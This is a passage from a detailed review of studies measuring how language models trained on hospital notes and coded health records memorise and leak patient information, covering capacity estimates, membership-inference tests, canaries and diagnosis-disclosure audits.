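These experiments varied how many times a model trained on the whole dataset, while Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, varied how often particular items occurred in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the unaltered text and another on the same text with planted items, including book passages, chat logs, test questions and biographies. Many of the biographies gave nine facts about a made-up person, such as birthplace, university and email address.

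The team randomly assigned each item to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together the planted items made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger. With the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger collection, of 500 billion tokens, memorised less on nearly every measure than those trained on the smaller one. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that the risk depends on how often sensitive text occurs relative to the size of the collection.

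Dilution reduced the effect of model size but did not remove it. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task at the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies.

The number of copies had a very large effect. The AUROC scores below come from a simple error-based membership test on the made-up biographies, using the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

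| Copies of the biography | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 |

This model has only about 0.06 bits of capacity per training token, so it cannot store much about an average document. Sixteen copies of a biography among 500 billion tokens were still enough for a fairly reliable test. A few repeated records can therefore be badly exposed even when the average capacity per token looks low enough to be safe.

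Sixteen copies were also enough to recover personal details from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. A tester who already had most of a biography could infer a missing fact with almost 100% accuracy, but a tester who had only the name succeeded much less often.

Testers could still recover the facts when the team planted reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. For biographies with many copies, a tester who had only the name did better on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings than on the one trained on exact copies. Hospital notes often restate a patient's history in new words at each visit, so counting identical passages would probably understate how often a model trains on the same facts.

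Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the planted text confined to one part of training. The finished model had not memorised text that occurred only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when the text occurred only in the last quarter than when the same items were spread throughout. They recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

### Counting exposures in OLMo 2

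A more recent experiment measured more precisely how many exposures it takes. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The original developers had published their own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so comparing the two models showed the effect of the inserted documents.

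For scientific papers inserted between 1 and 32 times, the average effect on the model's predictions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. With the cut-off set so that 1% of outside documents would be false alarms, the test found the following shares of the inserted papers:

| Exposures | Papers detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. They also depend on the tester having a copy of the model trained without the documents, which no real outsider would have. Without any reference model, test results for documents inserted once were close to guessing.

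Banaei and colleagues' results also complicate the advice to place sensitive text early. A document's effect faded as training went on. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted after step 20,000 kept up to 82%. But the early documents had a much higher peak because the learning rate was higher then. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the early documents were about as easy to detect in the finished model as the late ones. Early placement may therefore help under some learning-rate schedules and do little under others.

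### How firm the capacity figure is

Other experiments give lower capacities than 3.6 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on random digits and found that capacity grew in proportion to size, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of very small models.

Part of the difference may come from the length of training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic biographies and found that they stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact occurred 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it occurred 100 times. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so even a set of 4 million strings was repeated about 500 times. A hospital that trains for 15 epochs will probably fill much less of its model's capacity.

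Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that all these estimates are too low. They looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, trying many training settings and allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), much faster than its parameter count.

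If that result held for large models, their capacity could be far above 3.6 bits per parameter. But the experiments on width used single-layer models and at most 49,920 facts. The comparison also leaves out the parameters in the table that represents each name, which grew as the team added facts. Adding layers increased capacity less than proportionally. For a model trained on hospital notes for a limited number of epochs, the lower estimates are probably more relevant than this one.

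### The sum for patient records

The argument that large models rarely memorise depends on their training data far exceeding their capacity. Hospital data are much scarcer. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) puts the notes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV together at about 2 billion tokens. MIMIC-III alone has roughly 700 million, less than 1/400 of the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3.

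The capacity available for each token is:

capacity per token = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ training tokens

For the largest GPT-2 model, trained on MIMIC-III:

1.5 billion × 3.6 ÷ 700 million ≈ 8 bits per token

The table gives the same calculation for other models, with a second column for the lower estimate of 1 bit per parameter. The first four rows are hypothetical and show the result if a hospital trained each model on the notes in MIMIC-III. The last two rows describe clinical models that researchers have tested for leakage.

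| Model | Training tokens | Capacity per token at 3.6 bits per parameter | Capacity per token at 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 700 million | 0.6 bits | 0.2 bits |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 700 million | 8 bits | 2 bits |
| T5, 11 billion | 700 million | 57 bits | 16 bits |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 700 million | 900 bits | 250 bits |
| Model of coded events, 49.5 million | 290 million | 0.6 bits | 0.2 bits |
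| Clinical model, 9 billion | 1 billion | 32 bits | 9 bits |

A token contains at most about 16 bits of information, because 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 tokens and these models' vocabularies are smaller. Most tokens in a hospital note contain far fewer, since the words before them narrow the possibilities. A value above 16 therefore means the model has room to store every word of the notes. On the higher estimate, T5 could hold more than three copies of MIMIC-III, and GPT-3 more than fifty.

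BERT's capacity of 0.6 bits per token is close to the bottom row of Morris and colleagues' test, where membership inference was only slightly better than guessing. On this view, Lehman and colleagues' failure to recover much from BERT is roughly what we would expect. But the view also supports their warning about larger models. Developers who train on web text can add data as they enlarge a model, but a hospital has a fixed number of patients, so every increase in size raises the capacity per token. On the higher estimate, a model with about 900 million parameters would have 4.6 bits for each token of MIMIC-III, the level at which membership inference was nearly always right in Morris and colleagues' test.

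The two clinical models fall on opposite sides of that level. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found only weak memorisation in the 49.5-million-parameter model, although its training settings imply several hundred epochs. When they trained a model on just 1,000 patients, it recalled planted canaries almost perfectly. If this model was the same size, it had about 140 bits of capacity per token. The 9-billion-parameter model, the subject of *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), has ample capacity for its training data.

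### Repeated training on the same patients

Spare capacity matters only if training fills it, and clinical models differ widely in how often they go through their data. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) describes training for 150,000 steps, each with 32 passages of up to 128 tokens. This is at most 614 million tokens, or about one pass over MIMIC-III. The T5 models in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* trained on the combined MIMIC notes for more than 15 epochs. Their 220 million and 770 million parameters give 0.4 and 1.4 bits of capacity per token on the higher estimate.

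Fifteen epochs is nearly twice the number of exposures at which Banaei and colleagues could detect most of their inserted papers. The comparison is loose because they inserted a few documents into a huge training run, while a hospital repeats its entire collection, so all the notes must share the model's limited capacity. Still, the reassurance in *Position* about text that occurs fewer than four times would not apply to these T5 models.

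Most patients also have more than one note. Someone testing whether a patient's records were in the training data can combine weak evidence from each note, as Jagannatha and colleagues did. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps with scientific papers and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.528 for a single paragraph, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers. Few patients have records as long as 500 papers, but a test that is close to guessing on one progress note may work much better on all the notes from a long hospital stay.

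Continued pretraining also puts the patient notes after the general text, an unfavourable order because models memorise more of what comes last, as Wei and colleagues found. Further training on other tasks may not remove much of what the model memorised. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through the developers' full programme of later training, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained.

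### What a pretrained model has room for

The 3.6-bit figure comes from small GPT-style models that Morris and colleagues trained from scratch. BERT and T5 have different designs and training tasks, so their rows in the table are rough estimates. The calculations also assume that all of each model's capacity is available, but a hospital usually starts from a pretrained model that has already used some of its capacity on general text.

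Subtracting the used part might not give the right answer either, because new training can overwrite old training, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues replaced their strings. A pretrained model might likewise store patient notes by overwriting some of its general knowledge.

This uncertainty makes little difference for the largest models. If general text had permanently taken up 99% of GPT-3's capacity, the rest would still hold about 9 bits for each token of MIMIC-III on the higher estimate, but only 2.5 on the lower one. The uncertainty matters more for models with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, which many hospitals can afford to train. These models have between about 1 and 16 bits per token before subtracting the capacity taken up by general text.

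## The view that leakage should be measured by what is learnt about a patient

On this view, leakage about a patient is whatever a particular person could learn about that patient only by using the model. Counts of reproduced text measure this poorly. They overstate the harm when the text is standard wording, and they miss it when a model reveals a diagnosis in different words from the record.

Suppose a model trained on Odile Varga's note writes "no fever, no chills, no cough". It may have copied this exactly, but the same words are in thousands of other notes, so nobody learns anything about Varga.

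Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the general argument in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which treats a disclosure as a breach when information leaves the setting in which people shared it. Whether that has happened depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which people shared it. For example, Varga's doctor may tell Varga's pharmacist about the insulin, but may not tell Varga's employer. A count of memorised passages does not reflect who receives them.

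Brown and colleagues also point out that facts about one person often appear in text about somebody else. Varga's diabetes may be recorded under family history in her sister's notes. A tester who searches the model's output only for text from Varga's own notes would miss a leak from her sister's.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* shows that exact matching can also miss memorised text, because models can make small changes to it that leave the content the same. *Position* argues that privacy research has concentrated on too few risks. Of the 1,322 papers from leading conferences that it surveyed, 92% dealt with memorisation of training data or with cryptographic protection of users' conversations, and fewer than 8% dealt with other risks, such as models that infer private facts from harmless-looking clues.

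### Templates and copied text in hospital notes

Hospital notes are repetitive because templates insert the same headings and normal findings into notes about different patients, and because staff copy text from a patient's earlier notes into new ones.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from one US health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a ten-word run that had already occurred in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The share in four common types of note rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Some of this duplication is template text, which recurs within a record when the same template is used at every visit.

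In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) traced the text in an intensive care unit's progress notes, using record software that logs the origin of every character. Of the text written by resident doctors, 50% was copied, 34% was templated and only 16% was typed or dictated. The copied share grew from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022.

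Templates inflate a count of memorised text without revealing much about any patient, but copying can make a patient's own details easier to memorise because the model trains on them more often. If ten of Varga's notes include the line about her bees, a model trained for three epochs will train on it 30 times. Copied text can also be wrong. Grattan and colleagues checked 173 notes and found at least one error linked to copying in 86% of them, so a model that reproduces a patient's notes may spread something false about the patient.

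Standard wording also distorts membership inference, because most tests average a score over every token in a passage. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, scored each token separately on text that contained personal details such as email addresses and telephone numbers. One of the two passages that seemed most memorised averaged 0.451 over all its tokens but only 0.243 over the private ones. They suggest that auditors who know which tokens are sensitive should check those directly.

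### What someone could learn from an appointment reminder

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* applies this view to a model trained on hospital-style notes. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, a general autoregressive model with 9 billion parameters, for three epochs on 378,035 notes. The notes covered 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States and still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), abortion or HIV. The researchers chose these patients to study the people whom a leak would harm most.

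They then tested what people with different amounts of prior knowledge could learn. At the lowest tier, the tester knew only a patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, which an acquaintance might know. The next two tiers added the patient's name and then some of their medications. At the fourth tier, the tester had the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest appointment, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. A billing clerk or anyone who had seen a reminder email would have these details. The last two tiers added parts of the note, first the reason for the visit and then the doctor's account of the complaint.

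Many earlier tests start near the top of this scale. A fine-tuning study at Yale, for example, gave models the beginning of a real patient note. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the nine-billion-parameter study, explained the objection to such tests in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*. If attackers need the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to extract anything from a model, they already have the kind of data they are looking for, so the added risk is small.

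At each tier, the model wrote a note about the patient. The researchers looked for runs of 30 tokens that matched the patient's real notes, and used another language model, GPT-5, to judge whether the generated note revealed a diagnosis. They removed from the prompts any medications that would reveal the diagnosis, and left out patients whose reason for visiting or account of the complaint mentioned it.

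Copying rose steeply with the tester's prior knowledge of the patient. When the tester had only public facts, an average of 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes. This rose to 85.6% when the tester had everything up to the account of the complaint. The largest increase came with the appointment details, before the tester had any clinical text. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one match, and those that did drew on an average of 2.81 different notes about the patient, so the details of one visit were enough to bring out text from others.

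The AUROC scores below measure how well the generated notes separated patients who had a diagnosis from those who did not. All of these patients were in the training data.

| What the tester knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
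| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Appointment details, reason for visit and account of complaint | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Public facts gave results close to chance. Appointment details were enough to reveal abortions and HIV infections fairly reliably, and adding part of the note made little difference. All the HIV infections in the model's notes at this tier were real, as were 98% of the abortions.

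These figures cover only the generated notes that clearly asserted or denied the diagnosis. For abortion, 76 of 200 notes did so, and only about 12 of those 76 were for patients who had not had one. For HIV, 62 notes did so, about 13 of them for patients without HIV. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 0.84 to 0.98 for abortion and 0.70 to 0.93 for HIV. The model also made no clear statement about abortion for more than a third of the patients who had had one.

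About half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis, but only 1% of the patients in the training data had HIV. Even a small rate of false alarms would therefore make a positive answer much less likely to be correct for a patient chosen at random.

The form of the prompt may also explain part of the jump at the fourth tier. At the lower tiers, the prompt described the patient. From the fourth tier on, it followed the layout of the practices' own notes, which open with these details. Someone with a reminder email would know them but might not know the layout. The study does not show how much the layout contributed to the jump.

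A person checked 300 of GPT-5's verdicts and found that 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts on generated notes that GPT-5 had based only on symptoms, and reversed 890 of them. The scores in the table include these corrections. Without them, the study would have counted many ordinary descriptions of low mood or poor sleep as leaks.

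### Why the comparison patients matter

A date of birth and a first name suggest a patient's age and sex, which make some diagnoses more likely than others. The researchers therefore compared patients in the training data with similar held-out patients.

For each diagnosis, they assembled four groups of 100 patients, one for each combination of having the diagnosis or not and being in the training data or not. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

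With public facts, the average AUROC was the same for patients in and out of the training data. Adding a name produced a gap of 0.020, and adding medications produced a gap of 0.024. With appointment details, the gap was 0.223, so the average for patients outside the training data was only about 0.52. Nearly all of the model's success at this tier therefore came from training on those patients' notes.

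The comparison also affects how individual results are interpreted. For abortion, the model scored 0.91 on patients in its training data and about 0.62 on patients it had never trained on, a gap of 0.29. Without the comparison group, a reader might attribute all of the difference between 0.91 and chance to memorisation, when more than a quarter of it came from good guessing. For HIV, the gap was 0.32 and the score for patients outside the training data was close to 0.50. But the HIV comparison is less reliable because matching left the infected patients in the two sets with a noticeably different balance of men and women.

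This design addresses a narrower question than Brown and colleagues do. They argue that a model should not make private facts inferable outside their proper setting, and a correct guess can do that. A woman whose employer learns of her abortion from a model suffers the same harm whether the model memorised her notes or inferred the abortion from her age. But withholding her notes from training would prevent the disclosure only if it came from memorisation. The gap between the two sets of patients is therefore the more useful number for deciding whether to train a model on patient records or to share one trained on them.

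### How much of the copied text was revealing

The researchers also sorted the text that the model had copied when given appointment details, and found that 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The template share was about 87.5% in the section where doctors go through symptoms by body system. In the history of the complaint and the past medical history, most of the copied text was specific to the patient and clinically revealing.

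Sorting by template did not identify all the harmless text. Of the continuous stretches of copied text, 45% also occurred in other patients' notes, and 4.9% occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Text that many patients share is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but it is not always harmless. A common phrase such as "presents with type 2 diabetes" still reveals something when the model attaches it to a named person.

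The count of copied tokens thus overstated the leak, but there was still a leak. Of the memorised tokens, 64% remained after the template text was removed, and the AUROC results separately show that the model had learnt facts about individual patients.

Doctors' copying of text from one note to another probably made the leakage worse. Of the stretches that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. The researchers take this as a sign that copied text is easier to memorise. The figure alone is weak support, because Steinkamp and colleagues found that about half of ordinary clinical text is duplicated. A better test would compare how often the model memorised copied passages with how often it memorised passages that occurred once. The researchers' explanation is still plausible, because repetition had a very large effect in the experiments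 on planted text described earlier.

The training run was also longer than it needed to be. The model's error on new patients was lowest after the first epoch, at 0.409, and had risen to 0.447 by the end of the third, while its error on the training notes kept falling. Stopping after the first epoch would have produced a model that predicted new notes better and had trained on each note once instead of three times. The researchers reported leakage only for the final model, so the study does not show how much less the earlier one would leak.

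### Six tests for models of coded events

The same problem is harder for models trained on coded events, because their training data contains no names and little free text to recognise. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, devised six tests for such models. The researchers wanted a model to suggest tuberculosis for a patient with weight loss and a cough, but not for a patient with knee pain whose record in the training data included tuberculosis.

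They tried the tests on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV to predict the next event in a patient's history. Neither they nor the developers of the original version give its number of parameters. *EHRMamba* (Fallahpour, Alinoori and colleagues, 2024) describes training the original on 22.6 million tokens from 93,787 patients for 15 epochs. The original predicted the next event correctly 38.8% of the time for training patients and 36.2% for test patients, which suggests limited memorisation at most.

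| Test | What the tester does | Result for EHRMamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Compares the generated events with the patient's real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitivity | Removes all codes for a sensitive condition from the prompt and checks whether the model generates it | Near chance to modest with age alone, better with more codes |
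| Probing | Trains a second model to detect sensitive conditions from the first model's internal summary of a record | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Membership | Uses the model's confidence to guess who was in the training data | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changes the patient's age and checks whether the prediction changes | In the two main examples, predictions were similar for patients of similar ages |
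| Subgroup | Repeats the tests on rare diagnoses and on patients aged 85 and over | Two concerning cases among the rare diagnoses |

The trajectory test shows again why similarity is a poor measure of harm. The model's most accurate predictions were short runs of common codes, mostly laboratory tests with normal results. Rare codes are the most likely to identify someone, and the model generated them less often than they occurred in the data.

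In the sensitivity test, the model predicted sensitive conditions better when it was given more information about the patient. With only the patient's age, the AUROC was 0.55 for infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, 0.62 for substance abuse and 0.60 for mental illness. With the first 50 codes in the record, it was 0.74, 0.75 and 0.72. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged a patient if the model generated the condition in more than 30% of its attempts. With 50 codes, they flagged 23 patients for infectious diseases, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental illness, but this identified only 2%, 8% and 11% of the patients who had those conditions.

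The scores alone do not show whether the model remembered these patients or made reasonable predictions about them. A comparison with held-out patients answered this question for the notes model, but Tonekaboni and colleagues report no equivalent scores here. They examined individual cases instead. In one, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which they considered sound reasoning. In another, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had visited the emergency department and soon gone home. The researchers saw nothing in the prompt to justify this and flagged it as a possible leak. But a doctor might also consider alcohol abuse in a middle-aged patient who keeps falling, so the case is not clear evidence of memorisation.

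The perturbation test was meant to resolve such cases. If a model has memorised one patient, changing that patient's age should make the prediction disappear. If it has learnt a general pattern, the prediction should be about the same for people a few years older or younger. In the two examples that Tonekaboni and colleagues discuss in most detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions for nearby ages were similar. The model was less likely to predict alcohol abuse for much older patients, as it should be.

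A toy model, built to check that the test could work, always generated a rare digit after a particular opening. Changing the first digit of the opening cut the rate from 100% to about 2.5%. Real memorisation is unlikely to depend so clearly on one detail. A model might identify a patient from a combination of laboratory results, regardless of age. Changing the age would then have no effect, and the test would wrongly classify the leak as general knowledge.

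### Patients who are easier to identify

Tonekaboni and colleagues looked separately at people whose records contain a diagnosis or procedure code that occurs only once in the training data. Such a code may be enough to identify a person in de-identified records, and everything else in the record can then be linked to them.

Tonekaboni and colleagues gave the model a patient's age and a rare code, then checked whether it generated a sensitive condition. Two codes produced high scores, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode. Both codes nearly name the sensitive category itself, so a tester who knew the code would already know most of what the model revealed. The researchers still regard these results as concerning because they could not rule out memorisation.

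They also tested patients aged 85 and over, who make up about 5% of MIMIC. The model did not generate a sensitive condition often enough to raise a flag for any of them. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, compared with up to 0.75 for patients in general. This is mildly reassuring, but sensitive conditions were rare in this group. With 50 codes in the prompt, only 0.6% of these patients had a record of substance abuse, so there were few chances to detect a leak.

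### A null result with a control

Stibbe and colleagues made the held-out comparison for coded events. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They tested it early in training, at the point where it predicted new records best, and at the end.

In the first test, the model predicted the next 100 events from part of a patient's history. It did better with more history, for both training and held-out patients. At the two later stages, and with at least 320 tokens of history, it was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on held-out patients. A count of correct predictions would have greatly overstated recall, because almost all of them came from ordinary clinical prediction.

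The second test used 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression. For each patient, the team found the shortest opening stretch of the record that no other training patient shared, and had the model generate 20 continuations from it. At the best stage of training, 16.4% of the continuations for training patients included depression, compared with 16.8% for held-out patients. The differences at the other stages were also within the range of chance.

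Identifying a patient uniquely was therefore not enough to make the model reveal the diagnosis. But this result is limited by the short prompts and the 1,000-token limit on each continuation. In about a third of the patients, the first depression code came after the thousandth token of the record, so a model that reproduced the record accurately might have stopped before reaching it.

The third test used canaries. The team trained a second model on the same records, with one of two random markers at the end of each. They then scored how strongly the model preferred the right marker:

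score = 2 × Pr[correct marker] − 1

The probability here compares only the two markers, so a model with no preference scores 0 and a certain one scores 1 or −1.

AUROC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best stage, while for held-out patients it stayed at about 0.50. The model had therefore memorised something, but very little about any one patient. Its score was above 0.1 for 30,529 training patients and below −0.1 for 22,311, so even a moderate preference was often for the wrong marker. Only one patient scored above 0.5 and only one below −0.5.

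A weak result like this could mean that the test is insensitive. Stibbe and colleagues checked by training a model on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 on those patients, and 979 of them scored above 0.5, while held-out patients remained at chance. The canary test can therefore detect strong memorisation. They do not report a similar check for the depression test, so the null result from that test is less secure.

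### Why the two results do not isolate model size

The notes model leaked a great deal and the coded-event model very little. The notes model was also about 180 times larger, but the two studies differ in almost every other respect, so the difference in leakage cannot confidently be attributed to size.

| | Notes model | Coded-event model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9 billion | 49.5 million |
| Training data | Free-text notes with names and dates | De-identified sequences of codes |
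| Patients | 26,948, all with a sensitive diagnosis | 228,508 |
| Training tokens | About 1 billion | 290 million |
| Starting point | Pretrained general model | No earlier training |
| Epochs | 3 | Several hundred |
| Prompt in the main disclosure test | Name, date of birth and appointment details | Shortest stretch of codes unique to the patient |
| Generated text | One continuation, always the most probable | 20 random continuations |
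| Diagnoses tested | Six | Depression |
| Measure | AUROC among notes that mention the diagnosis | Share of continuations that include it |

Identifiers may be the most important of these differences. In the notes, a patient's name and date of birth come just before the clinical details, visit after visit, so the model has many chances to learn to link them. A de-identified sequence has no name or date of birth, so a tester has to pick out the patient by an unusual order of common codes, which is probably a much weaker cue. The names also let the testers ask about a particular person without knowing anything clinical.

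The coded-event model memorised little even though it trained for far more epochs, which would normally increase memorisation. This may be because it had far less capacity for each token. The general model's earlier training could also matter, since a model that can already process English has less to learn before it can store a patient's distinctive details.

The choice of diagnosis makes the contrast look larger than it is. Depression is the only condition both studies tested, and it was the notes model's worst result. With appointment details, its AUROC for depression was 0.58, with a confidence interval that included chance. The two studies would have looked more alike if Stibbe and colleagues had tested for HIV or abortion, or if the notes study had tested only for depression.

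Nor does strong memorisation require a larger model, since Stibbe and colleagues' overfitted control was apparently the same size as their main one.

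## Whether results from BERT and GPT-2 carry over to T5 and GPT-3

Lehman and colleagues experimented only on BERT, so their warning about T5 and GPT-3 was a prediction. But they trained BERT in two sizes, and other researchers have since tested GPT-2, T5 and the same clinical BERT models in different ways. These results give some idea of how much of the expected leakage would come from model size and how much from the training task.

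### The search for patients' conditions in BERT

Lehman and colleagues put names back into the de-identified notes of MIMIC-III by drawing them at random from US government lists, and they gave every patient a different surname. Hospital staff rarely use names in these notes, so only 27,906 of the 46,520 patients had a name anywhere in their notes, and only 0.3% of sentences contained a patient's surname. The tests covered just the patients whose notes included a name, because a model cannot connect a condition with a name it has never trained on.

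The team continued BERT's pretraining on about 400 million words of notes for roughly 29 epochs. They also trained two versions that should have leaked more easily. They trained one on notes with the patient's name in front of every sentence. For the other, they replaced the notes with short artificial sentences, each linking a named patient to one of that patient's conditions.

The tester had to work out a patient's conditions from the name alone. The team drew up two lists of possible answers, one of 6,841 diagnosis codes from the patients' records and one of 2,672 conditions that a program had found in the notes. The average patient had about 14 of the codes on the first list and 30 of the conditions on the second.

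In the fill-in test, the team gave the model a sentence with a gap at the end, such as *Mrs. Odile Varga is a yo patient with ____* ("yo" is short for "years old"). They then ranked the conditions by the model's score for how well each one fitted the gap. AUROC here is the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient does not have.

The smaller BERT scored 0.614 on the code list and 0.529 on the text list. A baseline that ranked conditions by how many patients had them, without using the model or the patient's name, scored 0.926 and 0.933. The frequencies came from MIMIC itself, which gave the baseline some advantage, but the gap is so wide that a tester would clearly have done better by guessing common conditions than by using the model.

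Adding a name before every sentence made little difference. The model trained on artificial sentences scored 0.784 on the text list with the name and 0.595 without it, so it had probably memorised some links between patients and conditions. Even so, it did worse than the frequency ranking. On conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, it scored 0.570 and the ranking scored 0.794.

The team also looked for information that BERT might store but not output when filling in a gap. They trained a small classifier on BERT's internal summary of a sentence containing a name and a condition. On the text list, it scored 0.946 with the name and 0.956 without it. A classifier built on ordinary BERT, which had never trained on hospital notes, scored 0.918 with the name. The classifiers had mostly learnt which conditions were common. When the team trained a separate classifier for each condition, so that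 frequency could not help, the scores ranged from 0.439 to 0.577, and most were close to chance.

Two simpler tests also found no evidence of leakage. BERT's internal representations of patients' names were no closer to those patients' conditions than to other people's. A classifier could not distinguish names that had occurred in the training notes from names that had not, with an AUROC of 0.508 for the smaller model and 0.501 for the larger.

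The results from generated text were less clear. Lehman and colleagues had the smaller BERT write 500,000 short passages and picked out sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition. The patient had the condition in 23.5% of these sentences, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT. They could not tell whether the clinical model had memorised facts about these patients or had only learnt which conditions are common in MIMIC.

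They also ranked the names in the generated text by how strongly the model seemed to favour them. For the model trained on notes with a name in front of every sentence, 84 of the top 100 belonged to patients, compared with 16 for the model trained on the ordinary notes. BERT can therefore leak names that occur often enough, although the software that picked out names made mistakes, such as counting "young" as a name.

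### What the larger BERT adds

The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, about three times as many as the smaller one. On the text list, its AUROC in the fill-in test was 0.667, compared with 0.529. This looks like a clear effect of size, but the team also ran the test with only a gap and no name:

| Model | Code list, with name | Code list, no name | Text list, with name | Text list, no name |
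|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 0.614 | 0.496 | 0.529 | 0.472 |
| Larger BERT | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Smaller BERT, longer training | 0.588 | 0.498 | 0.511 | 0.456 |
| Larger BERT, longer training | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.469 | 0.454 |

On the text list, the larger model gained 0.138 with the name and 0.058 without it. The tester gives no name in the second case, so at least that part of the gain cannot come from remembering a patient. On the code list, the larger model gained more without the name (0.064) than with it (0.040).

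The rest of the gain on the text list may not come from the name either. The team removed the name by deleting the whole sentence around the gap, including the words "patient with", which indicate what kind of phrase comes next. The larger model may have made better use of those words. Repeating the test with somebody else's name in the sentence would help to settle this, since an unchanged score would mean the original name contributed nothing.

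After longer training, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on both lists when the sentence included the name. This is hard to explain if the scores measure memorisation, which normally increases with training. The longer runs lasted about 40 epochs and used only short passages, so training length was not the only difference from the main runs. Even so, the reversal suggests that the fill-in scores mostly reflect which conditions each model tends to predict in general.

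The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that larger models leak more, and Lehman and colleagues did not present them as evidence for it. They give the warning in their list of limitations, where they write that autoregressive models such as GPT-2 may be more prone to memorisation and that larger models, such as T5 and GPT-3, are "likely to heighten the risk of data leakage if trained over EHR" (electronic health records).

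They also acknowledge that their methods were fairly simple, that names are unusually rare in MIMIC, and that a different way of choosing which words to mask during training might have changed the results. They advise researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

The choice of gaps may matter a great deal. The team prepared three fixed patterns of gaps for the notes and reused them throughout training. If each pattern hid a fresh 15% of the words, the share of words that BERT ever had to predict was:

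1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

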